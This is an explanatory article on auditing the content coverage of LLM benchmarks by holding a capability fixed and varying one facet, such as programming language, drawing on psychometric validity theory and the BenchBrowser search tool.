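# Auditing benchmark coverage by holding a capability fixed and varying one facet at a time

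## What a benchmark score claims and what content validity asks

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with rules for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmarks for large language models (LLMs), which are programs that produce text or computer code in reply to a written request, often produce a single score for a broad ability such as "code generation". If a model scores 86% on a benchmark where nearly all the tasks ask for a program in Python, that score may be accurate but of little use to someone who writes software in Go, another programming language.

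Cases like this are easy to find. *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) used five well-known benchmarks, three of which (HumanEval, MBPP and Mercury) contain only Python tasks. Only one of the five includes Go, and in its Go tasks the model describes code in words rather than writing it. By contrast, *AutoCodeBench* (2025) spreads its problems fairly evenly over 20 languages, including Go.

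An auditor can look for such gaps by keeping the ability fixed, changing one feature of the tasks (here, the language), and comparing the number of suitable tasks for each version. What a gap means depends on what people can justifiably conclude from a test score, which psychologists were debating long before language models existed.

### From items to a capability

An item is one question or task with its scoring rule. One HumanEval item is to write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold. A suite is the pool of items under audit, whether from one benchmark or twenty, and the score is usually an average over items. Freiesleben (2026) points out in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that these parts closely match those of a psychological test. The capability is the broad ability that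 people take the score to measure. Psychologists would call it a construct, which is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, so testers have to measure it through items.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, distinguishes the two inferences needed to get from benchmark items to a capability. Suppose a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. The first inference is that it would do about as well on more questions drawn in the same way. The second, more ambitious inference is that the model has strong reasoning ability, which is supposed to hold for differently worded questions, other formats and real use. More items and tighter error bars strengthen only the first inference.

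Some made-up numbers show why. Let 10 of the 500 items be in Go. A model with 430 right answers could have solved all ten Go items and 420 of the other 490, or no Go items at all and 430 of the others. The score is 86% either way. In general, a pooled score is a weighted average:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the model's success rate on one kind of item, and each w is that kind's share of the suite. If Go items make up 2% of the suite, a model whose success rate on them fell from 100% to 0%, with no other change, would lose two points overall. The loss would be the same in a suite ten times larger with the same proportions.

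Kearns (2026) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis, that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. This is understandable, since users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular benchmark. Kearns hopes that using many benchmarks for one ability will help, because their separate flaws should average out. That seems right for flaws that differ between benchmarks, but averaging can't correct an omission they all share. HumanEval, MBPP and Mercury all test Python, for example, so pooling them still leaves other programming languages untested.

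### Validity, content validity and underrepresentation

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of a score. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick attributes validity to the meaning people attach to scores and to what they do because of that meaning, writing that "Validity is not a property of the test or assessment as such". A Python suite can therefore be called valid only for a particular interpretation of its scores. It may be good evidence for "this model writes short Python functions well" and poor evidence for "this model is good at code generation".

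In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics word problems, to be generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They ask for more clarity when the same items are interpreted as measuring "logical reasoning", which is a broader claim.

Freiesleben compares Messick's account with two rivals. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the construct really exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from its expected relations to other constructs, and testers check whether the scores follow that pattern. Freiesleben sides with Cronbach and Meehl, partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute. This disagreement matters less for coverage than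 one might expect, because all three accounts call for a representative sample of items, under different names.

That demand is the core of content validity: the degree to which a test's items represent the whole domain the test claims to measure. Messick divides it into relevance and representativeness. Each item has to belong to the domain, and the items together have to cover all its important parts. An all-Python suite passes on relevance, because every item really is a coding task, and fails on representativeness if the claim is about coding in general. (Language is only one way to fail. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter has the example of a "coding ability" benchmark made up entirely of Python function completion, with no debugging, system design, documentation or code review.)

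Messick calls this failure construct underrepresentation, meaning that the test "fails to include important dimensions or facets of the construct". With human test-takers, the worry is often that scores will be unfairly low because the test leaves out something that would have let people show what they can do. With models, scores can be too low or too high. If a benchmark barely tests Go, a model that is unusually good at it gets almost no credit, and a terrible player loses almost no points.

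How much a benchmark leaves out depends on what counts as important, and Messick allows more than one standard for that. Test designers can look at what people do in a field or at what distinguishes its experts, and the two standards would usually require different tasks.

Messick calls the second threat construct-irrelevant variance, in which something other than the ability being measured raises or lowers scores. The Stanford chapter imagines a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site. The models that score highest trained on that site and have memorised the solutions. Counting items per language would not reveal this, so a coverage audit addresses only one of Messick's two threats.

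Content validity is easy to confuse with face validity and reliability. Face validity is whether a test looks right. A hundred Python exercises labelled "code generation" look like a coding test to any programmer who opens a few of them, but those few wouldn't reveal that Go is missing. Reliability is whether a measurement repeats. If the same model scores 86% on the same hundred exercises twice, the result is reliable, even though Go is still missing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, likewise notes that a benchmark can yield a steady score while persistently under-covering what it is meant to measure.

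### Convergent validity

Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same capability. The usual check is whether two benchmarks rank models in the same order, and sometimes they don't. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) compared a multiple-choice test on Hinduism with passage-completion items on the same subject from another benchmark. Models at the top of the first ranking could fall nearly to the bottom of the second.

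Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) report the broadest check so far in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and, after dropping eight for technical reasons, correlated the model rankings. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Many of the correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias were near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't call this bad construction, since a concept like bias may have several parts that don't correlate.

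A high correlation between two capability benchmarks doesn't establish which ability they have in common. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did (regression weights of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept).

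Two all-Python benchmarks may rank models identically without testing Go, so the Go programmer can't treat agreement between benchmarks as evidence of coverage.

### The audit in four steps

Diddee and colleagues describe a direct way to look for gaps in content, and built a search tool to carry it out. It has four steps:

1. Fix the capability, for example code generation.
2. Choose a facet, meaning one respect in which tasks of that capability differ (the term has a longer history in facet theory). Programming language is a facet of code generation; literary genre is a facet of creative writing. Each value of the facet, such as Go or historical fiction, is a variant.
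3. For each variant, find the relevant items in the suite. An item is relevant if success on it is evidence of competence at the capability in that variant.
4. Compare the variants. The difference in coverage between them is the spread.

An auditor changes only one facet at a time so that any difference in coverage can be traced to that facet. If the auditor compared short Python exercises with large Go projects, a shortage of large Go projects might come from having too few Go items or too few large projects. In an audit that used this procedure on about 70,000 items from more than 20 suites, the proportion of relevant items was far lower for Go than for Python.

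Someone choosing a model has a reason to run such an audit. Diddee and colleagues observe that one practitioner may use "coding ability" to mean Python syntax, while another may mean concurrency in Go (programs that do several things at once). The same suite can serve the first well and the second badly, as one would expect if validity belongs to interpretations of scores. If the second practitioner finds hardly any Go items, they can treat Go as untested, look for a benchmark that includes it, or write some items.

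Benchmark builders can also use the audit, ideally before publication. A builder who finds a gap can fill it, or keep the items and claim less. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) offers some precedent for claiming less. It treats scores as meaningful only so far as the tasks represent the intended domain, and presents its own scores as evidence of observed performance rather than underlying competence.

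### How benchmark papers handle definition and sampling

An outside audit would be less necessary if benchmark papers routinely defined their domain and sampled from it carefully. Bean and colleagues checked how many do. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers chose and coded the final 445.

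Of the 445 papers, 78.2% define what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. The counts in the paper's appendix instead put contested definitions in the majority, with 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, so "about half" is the safest reading. Most papers (61.2%) describe what they measure as a composite of several abilities. Coverage matters for these papers because a sample of items can miss parts of the composite.

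Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. They sort the papers by sampling method, and a paper can use several.

| Sampling method | Used at least in part | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define the space of tasks, then pick items strategically | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: filter a larger set by stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
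| Convenience: take data that is readily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random: define the space of tasks, then draw at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The low figure for random sampling doesn't by itself show poor coverage, because strategically chosen items can cover a domain well, perhaps better than a random sample would. Convenience sampling is the bigger worry. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam's writers chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so results on those questions wouldn't predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. The benchmark lacks large numbers because the exam did, not because anyone decided to exclude them. Python probably came to dominate code benchmarks in much the same way, though the review doesn't examine that.

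Of the papers, 53.4% present some evidence that their benchmark is valid. Even an argument that the tasks resemble real coding work counts as evidence here. Only 35.2% compare their results with those of other benchmarks for similar abilities, which could provide evidence of convergent validity, and 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compare models.

The reviewers coded the claims as consistent with the scope of the paper's own definition in 435 cases and as inconsistent in only 18. If that's right, benchmark authors seldom claim more than their definitions cover, and the problem is that the definitions are broader than the items or that readers later read too much into the score.

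All these figures are rough. Most papers had a single primary reviewer, and on the 46 that two people reviewed, agreement was moderate (an average kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and everything after 2024. It records how authors chose their items, but not how many ended up in Python and how many in Go, which somebody would have to go through the items to count.

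## Facets, variants and what it means to hold a capability fixed

An auditor who counts the Python and Go items in a suite has chosen to sort by programming language. The auditor could instead sort coding tasks by length, subject, or whether the model starts from an empty file. Each choice gives a different picture of the same suite, and some are impossible to interpret. People who write psychological questionnaires have the same problem, and the social scientist Louis Guttman developed facet theory to address it.

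### Guttman's mapping sentence

Guttman treated the items on a test as a small sample from a universe of possible items, perhaps infinite. To sample it sensibly, a tester needs a description of the universe that doesn't depend on which items already exist. Guttman described it with a mapping sentence, an ordinary sentence with slots. Each slot holds a set of alternatives, called a facet.

In intelligence testing, for example, one facet is the material (verbal, numerical or spatial) and another is the mental operation (recalling, applying or inferring a rule). Long division requires applying a rule to numerical material. The two facets give nine combinations, and a tester who wants to represent intelligence as a whole would write some items for each, rather than only vocabulary questions because they are easy to write.

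The sentence also states who takes the test and what counts as doing better. Guttman required every item's possible answers to be ordered from high to low by the same standard. For intelligence, that standard is correctness according to an objective rule. "Do you enjoy puzzles?" has no correct answer, so it isn't an intelligence item, even if people who enjoy puzzles tend to do well on the test.

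A mapping sentence for code generation could look like this:

> When someone asks model *x* in English to write {a function, a one-file program, a program of several files} in {Python, C++, Rust, JavaScript, Java, Go}, starting from {scratch, existing code}, the model produces code that does {everything … nothing} the request specified.

In symbols, this is a mapping M × S × L × B → R, where M is the set of models, S the sizes, L the languages, B the starting points and R the range of results from best to worst. The three content facets S, L and B give 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 kinds of item. The HumanEval task of checking whether any two numbers in a list are close together belongs to only one kind, writing a Python function from scratch.

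A content facet is a set of alternatives for one slot in the task description, and a variant is one member of that set. Holding the capability fixed means swapping one variant for another and leaving the rest of the description unchanged, including what counts as success.

Holding a capability fixed is hard because a query can leave other facets unspecified. Diddee and colleagues searched for items with phrases such as "write a function in Go", changing only the language from one query to the next. The phrase also fixes the size of the task, but it doesn't specify whether the code is written from scratch or extends existing code. If the Go items in a suite mostly extended existing code and the Python items mostly started from scratch, the results of the two searches would differ in more than language, and we couldn't tell from the queries.

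The standard of success can change too. The same audit varied creative writing by genre, from fantasy to historical fiction. A wristwatch is a mistake in a story set in Tudor London, but not in a fantasy story. If the scoring rule considers only plot and prose, the capability stays the same across genres, but if it penalises the wristwatch, the historical fiction task also tests knowledge of history.

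Psychologists mostly use facets to build tests. Oosterveld, Vorst and Smits (2019), in *Methods for questionnaire design*, sort ways of constructing a questionnaire into six methods and describe facet design as the one that aims at content validity. Their example, a questionnaire on fear of the dentist, has a time facet with four values: at home, on the way, in the waiting room and in the chair. The designers crossed this with facets for the patient's reaction and the situation. One combination is being afraid, at home, while thinking about the dentist performing treatment. The designers settle the combinations before anyone writes an item, so the writers know what content they need. A benchmark auditor instead starts with items that other people wrote and has to devise a sentence to sort them.

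### Two other meanings of "facet"

In personality psychology, a facet is usually a narrower trait beneath a broad one. *50 Facets of a Trait*, an editorial in the *European Journal of Psychological Assessment*, bases this usage on Hans Eysenck's scheme, whose levels run from single responses up through habits and traits to types. On this view, a person's answer to an item depends on the broad trait, something specific to the facet, and error. Proposing a facet therefore means claiming that people differ in some way the broad trait doesn't fully explain, and that claim needs statistical support. The editorial mentions "negative self-esteem", a supposed facet of self-esteem that turned out to reflect verbal ability because its items were negatively worded.

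Guttman's facets classify tasks, so a researcher can define them before testing anyone. Calling Go a variant of code generation implies only that items can differ by programming language, not that models have a separate Go ability. To find out whether the classification matches any pattern in the results, facet theorists check whether items of the same kind group together statistically. In intelligence tests, verbal, numerical and spatial items each form such a group.

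In Guttman's terms, programming language is a facet and Go is one of its values. The personality usage applies the word one level lower, to each narrow trait, so Go itself would be a facet. Diddee and colleagues use the word both ways, calling programming language a facet in their text but listing Python, C++ and Go under the heading "Facet" in their tables.

The word "facet" has yet another meaning in generalizability theory, a statistical framework that Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed to estimate how much a score would change under different measurement conditions. In this theory, a facet is one of those conditions, such as the rater or the day of the test. If two teachers give the same essay different marks, the tester treats the difference as a source of error and wants to know how many teachers' marks to average. For a language model, the wording of the prompt is a facet of this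 kind. Programming language could be one too for someone who wants a single figure for coding in general and regards differences between languages as noise, but a Go programmer choosing a model needs to know about those differences.

### A facet audit of two questionnaires

Diddee and colleagues cite a precedent for their procedure from health psychology. Landsheer and Boeije (2010), in *In search of content validity*, examined two scales that measure self-regulation, roughly the ability to steer one's own behaviour towards a goal. They wanted to know whether the items suited patients with obesity. A scale might measure self-regulation well in general and still contain little about, say, eating when one isn't hungry. (Oosterveld and colleagues cite the work as an illustration of how to improve the Obesity Cognition Questionnaire.)

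Landsheer and Boeije used what they call qualitative facet analysis, which applies Guttman's theory to the content of the items. The analyst relates the concrete phrases in the items to the content that the construct and its theory require, and looks for similarities between items. This shows which topics have too many items and which have too few. It can also suggest a structure for a later statistical test of whether people's answers group as expected. Landsheer and Boeije found ways to improve the content of both scales.

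This is close to what a benchmark auditor does, but nobody will read 70,000 benchmark items the way they could read a whole questionnaire.

Diddee and colleagues cite Landsheer and Boeije for the procedure of holding the capability fixed while varying a facet, which is a reasonable use of the precedent. They also cite them for the rule that large differences between variants signal low content validity. Landsheer and Boeije's abstract doesn't contain this rule, and the rule doesn't follow from the method the abstract describes. A topic is underrepresented when it has fewer items than the theory calls for, whether or not it has fewer items than another topic.

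Suppose a theory of self-regulation in obesity gave eating four times the importance of sleep. A scale with twelve items on eating and three on sleep would have the right balance despite the large difference, while a nearly even split of eight and seven would underrepresent eating. Diddee and colleagues' rule works only if the variants should have about equal coverage, which requires a separate argument.

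### Conditions for a clean facet

Oosterveld and colleagues give two sets of conditions. The facets should be independent of one another. Within each facet, the categories should be mutually exclusive and should together cover the whole domain. Applied to benchmark items, that comes to roughly the following:

- The variants should all answer the same question about the task. "Python" and "Go" answer "in which language?", but "short" doesn't.
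- They should be at the same level of detail. "Python" and "compiled languages" don't belong in one list, because the second is a whole group of languages.
- No variant should contain another. TypeScript is an extension of JavaScript, so an auditor who lists both needs a rule for code that is valid in either.
- Changing the variant shouldn't change other features of the task along with it.
- Every variant should still be an instance of the capability, with success meaning the same thing throughout.

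Covering the whole domain is the easiest condition for an audit to relax. There are hundreds of programming languages, and an auditor who compares six can still learn something about those six. But a full classification would need a place for all the others, and for items that name no language, such as a puzzle that the model may solve in any language.

The last condition causes the most argument. For example, it is unclear whether writing a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is the same capability as writing a Rust function. A Rust function usually sets out steps for the computer to follow, whereas an SQL query describes the data wanted and leaves the steps to the database software.

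There is a decent case that writing SQL and writing Python are the same capability. Both turn a request in English into something a computer can run, and a tester can score the result by running it. The HumanEval task about close numbers can also be done in SQL, by pairing each number in a table with every other and looking for a pair whose difference is below the threshold.

Much of what people write in Rust, such as device drivers, has no sensible SQL version. SQL items also tend to come with a database description that the model has to understand first. Replacing Rust with SQL therefore often changes the subject and the starting material as well as the language. An auditor could reduce this problem by comparing the two languages only on questions about tables of data.

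SQL belongs in the audit if someone uses the score to make a claim about generating code in general, and a shortage of SQL items then matters. SQL is outside the scope of a claim about writing functions in general-purpose languages.

Test results probably can't settle whether two kinds of item test the same capability. Oosterveld and colleagues describe a check in which responses to items of the same kind should resemble one another more than responses to items of different kinds. If models' results on SQL and Rust items separated in this way, that would support distinguishing the two, but it wouldn't show that one of them isn't coding. Verbal and spatial items also separate, yet psychologists still count both as tests of intelligence.

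Debugging raises a different difficulty, because some errors are harder to detect than others. Diddee and colleagues vary it by type of error: syntax error, runtime error, logic error, security vulnerability, performance issue and memory leak. A syntax error breaks the grammar of the language, and the software that reads the code will normally reject it and point to a line. A program with a memory leak may run and give correct answers, but it keeps memory it no longer needs, and the fault may only show after hours of use.

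Finding the leak takes quite different reasoning, but the capability can stay fixed because both tasks fit a plain definition of debugging, which is to take faulty code and return code that works as intended. The problem is that the list's first three entries describe how a fault arises or shows itself, while the others describe the harm it does. A memory leak is a performance issue, often comes from a mistake in the program's logic, and can crash the program while it is running, so one item could reasonably count under four of the six headings.

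Memory leaks are more common in C++, where programmers often manage memory themselves, than in Python, which frees most unused memory automatically. If a suite made up mostly of Python tasks contained few memory leaks, that might be because it had few C++ tasks rather than because its designers neglected that type of error. To tell which, an auditor would have to compare error types within the C++ tasks alone.

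A cleaner facet would be when or how the fault first shows up: before the program runs, as a crash, as a wrong answer, or as excessive use of time or memory. Security vulnerabilities would need their own category, for faults that show up only when someone attacks the program. An item that fits more than one category would go under the earliest.

### Mixed facets in an actual audit

Diddee and colleagues intended the variants of each capability to differ along a single axis. This holds for some capabilities, such as translation, which varies by target language, and data analysis, which varies by type of chart. For others, the published lists combine several facets under one name.

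| Capability | Name of the facet | Published variants | What actually varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | Destination type | Multiple cities, under a budget cap, Asia, Europe, rural village, weekend only | Destination, number of stops, budget, length |
| Product reviews | Review sentiment | Mixed, negative, detailed, brief | Sentiment, length |
| Email composition | Communication tone | Follow-up, formal business, urgent request, apologetic, casual friendly, thank you | Tone, purpose, urgency |
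| Event planning | Event scale | Small dinner party, birthday celebration, large conference, fundraising gala, corporate retreat | Size, occasion |
| Research methodology | Research approach | Experimental, quantitative, observational, case study, qualitative, mixed methods | Study design, type of data |

A cheap weekend in a Tuscan village would fit four of the six trip-planning variants at once. Every email has both a tone and a purpose, so a formal thank-you note fits two of the email variants, and one that also follows up on a meeting fits three. In the research list, most experiments are also quantitative studies, and a mixed-methods study combines quantitative and qualitative work by definition. The review list is supposed to vary sentiment but has no positive reviews. Diddee and colleagues planned six variants per capability, but the published table has only four for this one.

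This mainly affects comparisons between variants. Someone who only wants to know whether benchmarks test apologetic emails can search for those and ignore the rest of the list. In the trip-planning family, weekend trips had the lowest proportion of relevant items and trips to multiple cities had the highest. These results don't show whether benchmarks neglect short trips, trips with a single destination, or both, because a tour of several cities usually takes longer than a weekend.

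Overlap also makes it impossible to treat the variants as parts of a whole. If a brief, negative review counts once as brief and once as negative, the percentages for the variants can add up to more than 100.

Splitting the lists by facet would solve most of this problem. For email, an auditor could fix the purpose as a request and compare formal with casual wording, then fix the tone as formal and compare requests, apologies and thanks. Collecting the results would take longer, but each result would concern only one facet.

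### Who chooses the facets

A language model generated the mixed lists. Diddee and colleagues started from Clio, an analysis of how people use Anthropic's Claude models, which had sorted a random sample of a million conversations into broad categories such as app development and digital marketing. One Claude model turned these categories into 50 general skills. Diddee and colleagues then gave the skills to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as seeds for generating 20 capabilities with six variants each. The starting point therefore had some connection with real use, but the model generated the variants.

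Diddee and colleagues checked by hand that the variants' wording differed enough for a keyword search to tell them apart. This is a sensible precaution for testing a search tool, but "brief" and "negative" pass the check easily even though one review may be both. To save money, they didn't ask annotators to propose or confirm the facets, and they acknowledge that the model may recall facets in a biased way.

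Oosterveld and colleagues' account of questionnaire methods suggests what the bias might be. In what they call the prototypical method, researchers ask people to name behaviour that exemplifies a trait, then keep the examples that others rate as most typical. This shows how people picture the trait. Facet design instead aims to cover the whole domain, including the parts that don't come to mind first. Asking a language model for six variants looks more like the prototypical method. The model listed Python, C++, Rust, JavaScript, Java and Go, which are all well known. It left out COBOL, which many banks still depend on, and R, which is popular with statisticians.

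If benchmark writers think of the same familiar cases that the model lists, the list will tend to omit the same variants that benchmarks omit, and the audit will overstate coverage. Diddee and colleagues don't estimate how large this effect is. It mostly weakens findings of good coverage. For example, a suite's uniform coverage of six familiar genres is poor evidence that it covers creative writing. A gap that the audit finds is still real, because adding COBOL to the list of languages doesn't add Go items to a suite that has few.

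Use cases can instead come from users, who know what they need. For a separate test of the search tool, Diddee and colleagues collected use cases from nine people who work on language technology, described in an appendix as graduate students, and asked each for a peer-reviewed paper showing that the use was common. The suggestions were specific, and one was creating charts with Matplotlib, a Python library. A small group of users from one field may therefore miss many of the same uses as the benchmarks.

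Experts can help where a field already has a good classification. Oosterveld and colleagues recommend facet design only when researchers know a domain's content and structure well. Programming languages and school grades meet that condition fairly well, so an auditor can use an existing list instead of having a model invent one. The tone of an email meets it much less well. A model's suggestions are a reasonable first draft in that case, provided that someone separates the facets and asks a range of users what is missing.

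The auditor should finish the list of variants before seeing any coverage results. Otherwise, they could make almost any suite look unbalanced by adding an obscure programming language, or balanced by leaving out Go.

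## Deciding which items are relevant to a variant

After listing the variants, the auditor has to find the items that belong to each. This requires a way to search the suite and a rule for deciding which items belong, and a mistake in either can produce a false result. For example, the auditor might report a gap in Go coverage that doesn't exist because the search missed Go items, or miss a real gap because the rule counted Python items as Go items.

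### Four ways to search a suite

The easiest way to find relevant items is to use existing labels, such as benchmark names, descriptions and tags. These usually describe a whole benchmark rather than its items. Diddee and colleagues point out that a "poetry" benchmark may contain no haiku, and that a task named Hindu Knowledge has questions about the hierarchy of gods but not the origins of sacred texts. A mixed collection of user requests may also contain a few Go questions that its labels don't cover.

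Keyword search can cover every item, but it matches only words, so it can return irrelevant items and miss relevant ones. A search for "Go" also returns items that use the verb, and a search for "Rust" returns questions about corrosion. Relevant items are missed because items often don't name what they test. WinoGrande, for example, tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to, but its items never use the phrase "pronoun resolution". Any programmer would recognise a HumanEval task as Python, but a search for "Python" would miss the task if the word didn't appear in it.

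An auditor can instead assign every item to a taxonomy and count the items in each category. Diddee and colleagues tried a similar method, which they call Shorthand. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, wrote brief labels for 5,000 items, each giving a main skill and up to three details. The researchers then trained a smaller model on those labels and had it label the rest. This covers the whole suite, but an audit can't use details that the labels leave out. If the label for a coding item mentions sorting but not the programming language, it doesn't help in an audit of languages.

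Semantic search compares meanings rather than words, so it can find a Python task that doesn't contain the word "Python". But it also returns irrelevant items when there aren't enough relevant ones. If an auditor requests 20 Go items and the suite has three, the other 17 results will be the nearest matches, probably code in other languages. The auditor then has to filter the results, usually with an LLM judge if the audit is large. An LLM judge is a language model that labels each item as relevant or not.

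### How BenchBrowser searches

BenchBrowser, the tool that Diddee and colleagues built, combines semantic search with an LLM judge:

1. **Rewriting.** GPT-5 mini turns the user's query into three short, made-up test items in various formats. For "understanding geopolitical tensions in Southeast Asia", it wrote a discussion question, a multiple-choice question and a fill-in-the-blank sentence. These look more like benchmark items than the query does.
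2. **Embedding.** Another model converts each made-up item into a long list of numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The index holds such a list for each of about 70,000 benchmark items.
3. **Nearest-neighbour search.** For each made-up item, the program finds the *k* items with the most similar numbers. It merges the three sets of results and keeps the best *k*.
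4. **Filtering.** GPT-5 mini, now acting as a judge, rates each item 1 (relevant), 0 (possibly relevant) or −1 (not relevant), so that the tool can drop the obviously unrelated ones.

Users get the remaining items in about five seconds and decide for themselves which are relevant. To evaluate the tool, Diddee and colleagues added a final judge, the same model with a stricter prompt, which labels each item "relevant", "partially relevant" or "irrelevant".

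They compared search methods by precision at 20, the fraction of the 20 retrieved items that the final judge labelled relevant or partially relevant. The queries included topics such as law, skills such as creative writing, and applications such as tips for winter gardening.

| Search method | Topics | Skills | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.304 | 0.310 | 0.045 |
| Keyword search | 0.529 | 0.654 | 0.320 |
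| Semantic search, query as typed | 0.763 | 0.768 | 0.572 |
| Semantic search, Shorthand labels | 0.884 | 0.815 | 0.572 |
| Semantic search, made-up items | 0.890 | 0.837 | 0.560 |

Semantic search clearly beats keyword search. Rewriting the query helps with topics and skills but not with applications, perhaps because the index contains few suitable items. However, the judge may be too lenient, because it gave at least partial credit to about 30% of randomly chosen items (top row), and few of those should belong to a given topic.

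Precision also doesn't show how many relevant items a search missed, which an auditor needs to know before reporting a gap. Diddee and colleagues report a best recall of 0.423 for the topics, on a smaller index of 28,000 items. Their formula defines recall as the share of a topic's own test set that appears in the results. That score seems inconsistent with a list of 20 items, because 28,000 items over 58 topics is about 480 per topic, and 20 is only 4% of that. Whatever the score means, it doesn't show how many Go items a search would miss.

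An auditor could check this directly by adding a few dozen known Go items to the index and counting how many the search returns. The check is useful because a search can fail without any sign in the results. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found a similar failure when they tested safety benchmarks by rewording items. For two benchmarks, one kind of edit never reached the program that scored the answers, and this wasn't visible in the reported numbers. Their audit was of a different type, and they don't claim that its faults carry over to others.

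### What counts as relevant

Both of BenchBrowser's prompts define relevance in terms of evidence. They tell the judge to consider whether an item requires knowledge that the user's task also requires, whether the skills would transfer, and whether success would increase confidence that the model can help with the task. In the final prompt, an item is relevant if a correct answer would "strongly imply" that the model can help with the user's specific goal. It is partially relevant if a correct answer would "somewhat imply" that the model can help with the broader topic or skill, and irrelevant if the answer would give no useful indication.

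This is a better criterion than a shared topic. A trivia question about who designed Java is about Java, but a correct answer is hardly evidence that a model can program in it. However, the prompt doesn't include an item's scoring rule, which can matter as much as the wording, as with the wristwatch in the Tudor story.

The criterion is hard to apply when the evidence is indirect. For example, the HumanEval task about close numbers, which the model has to solve in Python, could reasonably count as relevant to the query "write a function in Java". The hard part is working out the method, which is the same in both languages, so a model that fails in Python will probably fail in Java too.

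The case against counting the item is that it doesn't test anything specific to Java. Java requires declaring the type of each variable and putting the function inside a class, and a model could get this wrong even after solving the Python version. Counting the item would also defeat the purpose of the audit. If Python items count for Java because programming skill transfers, they also count for Go and Rust, and every language gets the same coverage no matter what is in the suite.

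One workable rule is to count an item as relevant to a variant if a model that could do everything in the capability except that variant would fail it. A model that knew every programming language but Java would pass a Python task, so the task doesn't count for Java. An item that lets the model choose the language doesn't count either, since the model could answer in Python. An auditor might still include such items if the testers could require answers in Java and run them.

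The choice of rule makes a large difference. Imagine a suite with 80 Python items, 8 Java items, 2 Go items and 10 that leave the language open:

| Rule | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: the item requires the language | 80 | 8 | 2 |
| Middle: open items count too | 90 | 18 | 12 |
| Lenient: any coding item counts | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Python has 40 times as many items as Go under the strict rule, 7.5 times as many under the middle one, and no more than Go under the lenient one.

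Diddee and colleagues note that items relevant to Java may be partially relevant to Python, so when they compare variants they count only items that the judge labels fully relevant. This rule is stricter than the one used for the precision scores above, but it may still let Python items into the Java results, depending on how the judge interprets "strongly imply". The judge labelled 29% of the items retrieved for Java as relevant, although the only programming benchmark in the published list is HumanEval, which is all Python. Before treating that figure as coverage of Java, an auditor should check how many of the items are in Java.

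### How well people agreed with the judge

To test the judge, Diddee and colleagues recruited ten people with experience in language technology. Three of them labelled each of the 20 items retrieved for each of 71 use cases, using the same three labels as the judge, giving 4,260 judgments. Practitioners had suggested 21 of the use cases, and another 20 already had a dedicated benchmark ("known validation"). The other 30 were the ten topics, ten skills and ten applications that the judge had scored highest, chosen to check whether those scores were too lenient.

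The table gives mean relevance, with 1 for relevant, 0.5 for partially relevant and 0 for irrelevant. The rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of items matches people's (1 is the same order, 0 is no relation), and Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among the people.

| Use cases | Judge mean | Human mean | Kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
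| Skills | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Applications | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Known validation | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Suggested by practitioners | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The averages are close for three of the five sets. Selection may explain some of the difference for skills, because use cases chosen for their high scores from one rater tend to score lower with another. The large difference for known validation comes mainly from six use cases, where the human mean was 0.40 to 0.75 lower. Diddee and colleagues attribute this difference to the short queries used for abstract benchmarks. Their query for one task, finding the hidden idea that unites unlike things, was "identifying the underlying concept for a given set of items", which annotators interpreted in different ways. This is a fair explanation, but queries in a facet audit are just as short.

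The low kappas need some care. Kappa compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

When nearly every item gets the same label, chance agreement is high and kappa can be low even if people rarely disagree. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), for example, two experts agreed on 66% of cases, but chance alone would have given 61%, so kappa was 0.12. High chance agreement probably explains much of the low kappa of 0.10 for topics, where a mean of 0.96 implies that at least 92% of labels were "relevant". It is a less convincing explanation for the practitioners' use cases, where the mean was 0.70 and kappa was still 0.13.

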